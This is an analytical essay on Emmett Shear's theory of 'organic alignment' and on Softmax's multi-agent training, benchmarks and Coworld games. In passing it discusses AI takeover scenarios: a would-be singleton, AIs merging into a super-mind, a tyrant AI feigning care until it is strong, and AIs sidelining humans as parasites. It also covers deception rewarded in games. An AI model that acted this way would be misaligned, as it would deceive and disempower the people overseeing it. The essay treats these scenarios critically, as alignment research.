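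In an online exchange, Shear compared failures of organic alignment to cancer and failures of hierarchical alignment to coups. He said organic alignment is never finished and every agent can make a mistake at every step, but an agent inside the basin gets better at staying there as it gets smarter. He regards endless growth as the mark of cancer, so in his view an AI trying to become a singleton, a single agent controlling everything else, has already turned cancerous. He told McKenzie that he would not press a button to become an all-powerful god, because he loves his family and it would be bad for them.

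If cancers are small and coups are large, Shear is offering more frequent failures in exchange for less serious ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many AIs fail and whether their failures are related. If one AI in a million turned cancerous, a population of 100 million would contain 100 cancerous AIs, which the others would have to contain. That sounds manageable if the failures are unrelated. But AIs that learned in the same way might fail for the same reason at the same time, which would look much more like a coup.

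### People, AIs and the cells of a body

Shear's main evidence is the human body. When McKenzie raised cancer as a counterexample, Shear answered that people usually avoid it because their cells "want to be a good liver cell", or whatever kind of cell they are. He thinks the immune system, like the police, only catches the exceptions.

Evolutionary biologists explain cooperation between cells differently. Nearly all the cells in an animal descend from one fertilised egg and share its genome, and most leave no descendants outside the body. A liver cell that stops dividing, to the body's benefit, still helps pass on copies of its genes through the body's eggs or sperm.

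The biologist W. D. Hamilton put this reasoning into a formula in 1964. Natural selection favours helping when rb > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that they share a gene by common descent. If b = 2 and c = 1, selection favours helping between genetically identical cells, where r = 1 and rb = 2, and works against it between unrelated individuals, where r = 0 and rb = 0.

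A person and an AI share no genes, so the way cells cooperate in a body gives us no reason to expect the two to cooperate. Copies of the same AI are more like the cells of one body, and they might cooperate with each other very well. This counts against the claim in Softmax's *Who we are* that the same kinds of agent will stay loyal both to people and to one another. The immune system helps keep a body's cells aligned with each other by killing cancer cells, but it also attacks a donated kidney.

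Shear could reply that AI developers aren't bound by genetics. In training, r could stand for the share of another agent's reward that an agent receives, and developers can set it as high as they like. But the cooperation would then come from the developers' choice of reward, and they would still need to show that it lasts after the reward stops.

A body's cells can still harm it, even though they start with the same genes. Cells mutate as they divide, and a mutant that divides faster leaves more descendants than its neighbours. Biologists call cancer a form of cheating because cancer cells ignore signals to stop dividing, fail to die when they should and use up resources that other cells need. Bodies suppress them partly with a protein called p53, which stops cells with damaged DNA from dividing or makes them destroy themselves. Most cells can also divide only a limited number of times,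 and immune cells kill many of the abnormal ones. Elephants have far more cells than people but don't get correspondingly more cancer, and they carry about 20 copies of the p53 gene where people have one.

Shear is right that much of this happens inside the cell, before the immune system gets involved. He mentioned that cells exposed to a cancer-causing chemical often kill themselves. But that response evolved in cells that share a genome, and elephants seem to have needed more of it as they evolved larger bodies. Cell suicide resembles a built-in safety rule at least as much as care.

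Softmax describes multicellularity as individual cells learning "to come together", but animal bodies form when the descendants of one cell stay together. In some slime moulds, separate cells do come together when food runs out. They form a stalk topped with spores, and about a fifth of them die to make the stalk. When unrelated strains mix, some cheat by putting fewer of their cells into the stalk and more into the spores. Slime moulds are a closer parallel than animals to unrelated agents forming a group, but the cheating makes them a less reassuring one.

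### Cooperation among strangers

Shear also appeals to human societies, and there he has a better case. People cooperate with strangers on a scale that Hamilton's rule alone can't explain. McKenzie observed that communities used to stop working well when they grew past about 150 people, while billions now live in one mostly functioning society.

One explanation for cooperation is that people meet again. Suppose that in each round two agents can each give up c to give the other b, and that after every round there is a probability w of another. If your partner helps until you fail to help back, always helping gets you (b − c)/(1 − w) on average, while never helping gets you b once and then nothing. You do better by helping when w > c/b. With b = 2 and c = 1, strangers can cooperate if the probability that they meet again is more than 1/2.

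The formula also shows how cooperation with a very capable AI could fail. If the AI gives up 1 unit to help a person and the person's help in return is worth only 1.1 units to it, the chance of another round has to be above 91 percent for cooperation to benefit the AI. If the person's help is worth less than 1 unit, cooperation doesn't benefit the AI however often they meet.

*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Beren, 2026), a talk about a world of many competing AIs, lists further conditions for cooperation. Agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from each other, and ways to communicate, remember past behaviour and punish cheats. They also need limited computing power, so that they follow rules such as "thou shalt not steal" instead of working out each time whether theft would benefit them. Beren shares some of Shear's optimism, arguing that competition itself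 produces cooperation because groups outcompete loners. AIs could also communicate and remember better than people, and they might read each other's internal states to catch deception.

Equal power is the condition most in doubt between people and AIs. Beren distinguishes an agent stronger than any other from one stronger than all the others combined, because a coalition can still restrain the first. Shear's plan for many AIs relies on that difference. But Beren thinks that AIs might merge into a "super-mind" if merging benefits them more than staying separate, and that this could end in a singleton, one agent in control of everything. Softmax itself describes organic alignment as a process in which "the 'we' of the cells becomes an 'I'". A singleton could therefore arise through voluntary mergers, without the selfish growth that Shear calls cancer.

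Human societies show that unrelated agents can become aligned, which is a good answer to the objection from genetics. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when one side no longer needs the other. People look after some who can give nothing back, and Shear hopes an AI's care would last in the same way, but people also keep billions of animals in factory farms.

### Evolution, police, tyrants and parasites

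Softmax points out that organic alignment is the form evolution has found most often. A critic replied that this is weak evidence, because evolution can't design from the top down. It can only modify what already exists, so the lack of central control in nature may reflect that limit. For example, no animal has wheels on an axle, though wheels work on carts. The examples from nature still show that organic alignment is possible among living things, but they don't show that it is the best choice for engineers who can plan.

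The same critic asked whether the scheme assumes that attack isn't much easier than defence. Shear answered that a group needs both members who try to stay aligned and an immune system for when they fail, and in the debate with Krier he imagined an AI police force. Neither answer shows that the defence would hold. If a single rogue AI could release a lethal virus, the police might only be able to investigate afterwards. Hierarchical alignment has the same problem if anyone can build an AI outside the hierarchy, so this objection doesn't favour either approach.

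Others have noted that human groups also produce tyrants such as Stalin and Mao, who rose with the help of people they later had killed. Shear's best answer is that other members can refuse to obey, as he says they eventually do with a mad king. But refusal works only if the tyrant needs followers, and an AI might be able to use copies of itself instead. His other safeguard is that a caring AI wouldn't want to rule, but a would-be tyrant can pretend to care until it is strong enough to stop pretending.

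AIs might also come to see humans as parasites on the group. In the conversation between plex and Audrey, plex argues that this could end badly even if the AIs aren't hostile. If AIs compete, those that devote fewer resources to people will slowly outgrow the rest. If a rule required every AI to support 100,000 people, AIs would meet it with as few resources as possible. Audrey's example of a better outcome is the mitochondrion, which supplies most of a cell's energy. Its ancestors were free-living bacteria, unrelated to the cell that took them in, and the partnership has lasted for well over a billion years. plex thinks people today would be horrified by a future in which they had so little say.

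Shear replies that AIs would learn, as people have, that anything that "wants to live and wants to thrive" deserves the chance. He also thinks people have to earn their place. In his view, an AI will judge whether it belongs to the group by how people treat it, and if they treat it as a slave, it will correctly conclude that it doesn't belong. This gives people a reason to treat such an AI well, but that reason holds only while the AI still wants to belong. Mitochondria have kept their place because most complex cells can't live without them, and Shear hasn't identified anything a very capable AI would need from people in the same way.

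## How Softmax tries to train agents that align with each other

Shear founded Softmax with David Bloomin and Adam Goldstein to find out by experiment whether artificial agents can learn to align with each other and eventually with people. Deep Tech Week's *Softmax* dates the founding to 2025. The oldest piece in Softmax's *Essays and research* is from March 2025, a month before the mission statement.

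Goldstein had co-founded the travel-search site Hipmunk and then joined the biologist Michael Levin's laboratory at Tufts University, where he studied how cells signal to each other, partly by electricity, and how simple living things solve problems. Softmax credits him with bringing the idea of organic alignment into its research, which helps explain why the company so often bases its arguments on bodies and cells. By November 2026 he had moved to the board with the title Founder Emeritus. The company then listed 21 staff besides Shear and Bloomin. Bloomin had spent two decades building large computing systems at Google, Facebook and Asana.

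Softmax describes its backers only as "a small group of individuals and organizations" and gives no amounts. In June 2025 it had no business model. Shear compared its position to early drug research, where a company has nothing to sell until it discovers something, according to TBPN Digest's *Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's new AI safety startup Softmax* (2025).

### From small groups to larger ones

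Softmax's original method is multi-agent reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train several agents in a shared environment, where each agent's best action depends on what the others do. The environments are simple, game-like worlds. In its mission statement, Softmax planned to start with agents that align in small groups and to check that its theory could detect this alignment. Each aligned group would then act as one larger agent, as cells act as one body. The larger agents would share a world of their own, where more capable agents would learn to align at the next scale. Softmax would repeat the cycle until the agents could join groups that include people.

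Softmax's plan is vaguest about how a group of agents comes to act as one. Five agents can score well together without behaving as a single agent towards anyone else, so the group also has to be trained as a whole. If Softmax rewarded groups for beating other groups, members might learn to be loyal to their own group and hostile to the rest. It could instead reward groups for helping each other, but it would then have to solve the original problem of getting agents to align with each other again, with groups as the agents.

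In June 2025 Softmax was running large simulations of small, conventional reinforcement-learning agents, not language models. Much of the early work went into software. The text used to train a language model stays the same whatever the model does, but in a shared world every action changes what the agents observe next. Shear said existing tools could not handle this at the scale he wanted.

### Inferring what someone wants

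Shear distinguishes an AI's capacity to align from whether it does align. He calls the capacity technical alignment, meaning the ability to infer a goal from evidence and act to achieve it, whatever the goal is. In his debate with Krier on The Cognitive Revolution, he argued that people give an AI a description of a goal rather than the goal itself, and the AI has to work out what they meant.

Shear listed several ways a robot can fail to do what it is asked. Krier brought up the textbook robot that is told to clean a room and puts the baby in the trash, and Shear said that this robot had inferred the wrong goal. Another robot might understand the request but not know which actions would achieve it. A third might weigh the request badly against goals it already had. Shear thinks people avoid the first mistake mainly because they are good at inferring what another agent believes and wants,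 an ability called theory of mind. Someone who already knows the seven things you are likely to ask for only has to work out which one you mean.

Krier thought language models had made instruction-following easier than people once expected. Shear considered technical alignment "the current heart of the problem" and said people were much better at choosing goals for an AI than at technical alignment. Softmax's present business partly supports Krier's view, since it relies on coding agents that turn a person's instructions into working game players.

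Shear wants to train theory of mind the way developers train language models, first on text of every kind and only later for a special purpose, such as customer service. He thinks agents should likewise start with every kind of social situation, including teams that form and break up, partners who help or compete, and rules that change. An agent that had only known one team could mistake that team's habits for how everyone behaves. This training is difficult because nobody has a complete list of social situations and somebody has to build them, whereas people had already written the text for language models.

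### Why learning together is hard

Suppose two agents each choose between gathering food and guarding the camp. Each scores 3 points if they take different roles and 0 if they take the same one. If both gather 80 percent of the time, an agent averages 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points by guarding and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 by gathering. Both therefore switch to guarding and fail again. Each agent was right about how its partner had been behaving, but the partner had changed by the time the agent acted on it.

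If both gather exactly half the time, neither can gain by switching, but they still clash in half the rounds and earn 1.5 on average instead of 3. To do better, they have to become different from each other. If one gathers 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, the first does best by gathering more and the second by guarding more, and they end up earning 3 each.

Theory of mind alone doesn't solve this. If two identical agents each foresee that the other will switch to guarding, both will keep gathering. They need a signal, a shared history or some accidental difference to settle who does what. Larger teams have a harder task. Four agents can choose among four roles in 256 ways, only 24 of which fill every role. Softmax says such settings need a learning process "as powerful as evolution or culture".

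### Agents that never stop learning

After the two agents settle into roles, they must still be able to switch them when a partner leaves or the rules change. Engineers normally train a model until it converges, meaning further training hardly changes it. Shear wanted agents that were converging but had not converged, because agents that settle too soon learn a task rather than how to deal with each other. Such agents can end up always responding the same way, so a guard keeps guarding even when its new partner is also a guard.

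Agents that keep changing risk the opposite problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network overwrites what it learned earlier when it learns something new. For example, an agent that guards for one team and then learns to gather for another may have forgotten how to guard when it returns to the first.

On Complex Systems, Shear described a related gap in current AI. He said engineers can train a model to score well on a given measure of success but are much worse at building one that notices when the measure is wrong. He thought AI got that kind of correction mainly when a company trained a new model, which by July 2025 happened about every four to six months. He expected the gap to close within two or three years. Softmax has not published a solution to lifelong learning, though in November 2026 one of its researchers was building architectures for it.

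Shear's answer is to have successors take over as each AI ages. People renew their institutions in a similar way, but every successor would have to be aligned anew, because Softmax believes that agents start out unaligned by default. A successor that copies everything from the old AI may inherit its rigidity, while one that starts afresh has to form its attachments again. If 99.9 percent of successors became aligned, each generation of 100 million AIs would still include 100,000 unaligned ones.

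### Measuring whether a group is one thing

A critic asked Shear how training in simulated worlds could produce an AI that follows a specification. Shear replied that it could not, and that he intended this because he distrusts fixed rules. Softmax therefore cannot judge its agents by how well they follow a specification, so it needs another way to tell when a group has aligned.

One candidate is Hoel's 2025 measure of causal emergence, *Causal Emergence 2.0*. Hoel starts with a system's possible states and the probability that each leads to each of the others. From these he calculates determinism and specificity, both between 0 and 1. Determinism is high when each state reliably leads to one particular next state. Specificity is high when the states overall lead to many different outcomes rather than a few. The strength of causation at that level of description is determinism + specificity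 − 1. Hoel then groups states, repeats the calculation, and attributes any increase in causal strength to the coarser description.

The two agents in the camp can illustrate this. They have four possible states, since both can gather, both can guard, or they can split the roles in either of two ways. Suppose that agents in different roles always stay in different roles, with a coin toss each round deciding who does which, and that agents in the same role always stay matched, with a coin toss deciding which role they share. Each state then has two equally likely successors, which is 1 bit of uncertainty out of a possible 2, so determinism is 0.5. The four outcomes are equally common overall, so specificity is 1 and the total is 0.5.

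The pair can also be described only as "different" or "matching". Each of these states always leads to itself, so determinism and specificity are both 1. The total is also 1, which is 0.5 more than the description of the individuals gives.

This result does show when a pattern belongs to a group more than to any of its members. But the calculation doesn't distinguish the two kinds of pair, although the matching pair never earns anything. It doesn't measure whether a group is good for its members, or whether they stay because they care or because someone forces them. It is also hard to apply to large groups. Ten agents with two roles each have 1,024 joint states and more than a million transition probabilities, and researchers could never check every way of lumping the states together. In a simulation, they can at least set the agents to any state and watch what follows, which they can't do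 with a real group such as a family.

### What Softmax has released

Softmax has released code, games and essays. Metta AI is its open-source project on how cooperation and alignment emerge among many agents. The agents' worlds come from MettaGrid, which is described on PyPI, the public library of Python software, as a fast grid-based environment. A third package, CoGames, let outsiders train agents and enter them in a competition called the Alignment League Benchmark.

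The benchmark tried to measure how good a teammate an agent is. According to Softmax's *the alignment league benchmark*, the organisers would draw teams at random from a population of agents, score each team as a whole, and see which agents raised their teams' scores. In its first game, Cogs vs Clips, agents on an asteroid had to gather resources, manage energy and fend off a hostile swarm. They could communicate only by moving and by showing symbols such as a heart, so they had to develop conventions and guess each other's plans.

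Random teams were a good design because an agent couldn't succeed by learning the habits of one partner. But the score mixed alignment with skill, since a fast miner would improve almost any team. Team members also shared one score, so they had the same goal from the start. The game could therefore test technical alignment, but not whether an agent with its own goals would adopt the group's. Softmax planned later versions in which agents would develop shared goals and values and play alongside people.

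Softmax retired CoGames before publishing results from any such version. A release signed on 30 May 2026 left only an empty package, and PyPI's *cogames* (2026) states that the old training commands depended on infrastructure "that no longer exists". By mid-2026 Shear was describing the company on X as a maker of "Massively Multiplayer Learning Environments".

The replacement is a platform of games called Coworlds. Each Coworld packages a game with its players and keeps results, logs and replays of every match, according to Softmax's *What is a Coworld?* A person and a coding agent such as Claude or Codex write a player, run it, study the match, change something and run it again. They can then enter the player in a league. Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* presents this as a continuation of the alignment work, arguing that today's AIs train on "static, single-player problem sets" while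 the real world is social and always changing.

The work has changed more than that suggests. In 2025 Softmax planned to have simple agents learn from each other in a shared world. League players are fixed versions of a program, so much of the learning now happens between matches, when a person and a coding agent revise the code. Entrants can still train players by reinforcement learning, and several games come from that field. Other games are for players that run on language models, which Softmax was not using in June 2025. The platform may produce more varied social situations than a small company could invent alone, which fits Shear's wish for broad training, but it gives less direct evidence about whether agents can form and maintain a group as they learn.

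In August 2026 Softmax's *Observatory* listed 44 Coworlds, including Cogs vs Clips. Some reward cooperation. In Softmax's *Hanabi*, four players see everyone's cards but their own and have eight hint tokens to help each other build five stacks in order. In *Babel*, four players have 24 rounds to give meaning to 16 invented symbols. A speaker has to describe a scene that combines one of four shapes, one of four colours and one of four counts. There are 64 possible scenes, too many for each to have its own symbol, so the players need something closer to a grammar. Partners rotate, and each speaker addresses each listener four times in a game.

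These leagues have produced hundreds of rounds of play, but the standings show only which player won, not whether its builders have made it more aligned. *Coworld*, Softmax's documentation for its current software, describes lobbies where people and AI agents play together, so the company could now study how agents treat people. None of the eight items on its list of research and essays is an experimental paper, and Shear wrote two of them with the language model Sonnet 3.7. Softmax has published no result showing that aligned groups combine into larger aligned groups, or that agents that learned to cooperate in its games go on to cooperate with people elsewhere. The company promises on its home page that skills such as cooperation and negotiation "carry into the real world", but that is still a hypothesis.

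Shear told McKenzie that a benchmark can't reveal an AI's failure to notice that it has the wrong target, because a benchmark is itself a fixed target. A league table has the same limitation. Even if Softmax varies the games and the opponents, a player could rise in every table without learning to notice when its target is wrong.

### Does the work mainly add capabilities?

Theory of mind helps an agent deceive as well as cooperate. A con artist has to know what the victim believes and wants, and may have excellent technical alignment in Shear's sense. If Softmax only makes agents better at reading others, they will be more capable but no safer.

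Several of its games reward deception directly. One is a version of Liar's Dice, in which players bluff about hidden dice. Others follow the party game Werewolf, where some players win by hiding who they are. In Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, seven players negotiate in free text before they move their armies. Another game ends with the members of the last surviving team competing against each other. There is a case for such games, since agents that have never met a liar will be easy to exploit, and researchers can't study betrayal where nobody can gain by it. But a league ranks players by whether they win, and good liars often win these games.

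Softmax replies that its method is "capabilities growth that leads with organic alignment the whole way". Agents would have to align at one scale before the company built more capable ones at the next. A researcher whom Softmax had funded argued for this order in an early essay, so the essay is not independent support. The order is sensible if the company can tell when agents have aligned and is willing to stop when they have not. The mission statement doesn't include a test that a group must pass before the next stage begins. The public platform weakens the safeguard further, because outsiders can make their players as capable as they like without passing any such test.

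*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the company's fullest argument that ordinary training leaves something out. Agarwal, who works at Softmax, starts from an online poll in which everyone presses one of two buttons. If more than half press blue, everyone survives; otherwise, only those who pressed red do. Red is always safe for the person who presses it, but the most people die when blue falls just short of half. Agarwal reports that language models often chose blue when they answered quickly and more often chose red when they reasoned at length. He warns that the answers change with the wording and prove little.

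He proposes Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution, which would train models in worlds where reputation, bargaining and broken trust have real consequences. Models became better programmers in a similar way, once they could run their code and see whether it worked. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has a test for whether an agent cooperated for the right reasons that is as clear as the tests for code. Agarwal also concedes that a world of many agents may "develop abilities to defect and conceal motivations faster in an arms race".

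That describes the danger fairly, and Softmax has not shown that its training avoids it. Companies with far more money are already making agents more capable, so Softmax may add little to that progress. But Softmax defends itself by saying it develops alignment ahead of capability, and it could test this. If Shear is right that intelligence helps agents stay aligned with their group, more capable players who had trained together should betray each other less often in games where players gain by betrayal and nobody can punish it. Softmax already has the games, the replays and players of varying skill, but it has not published that comparison.
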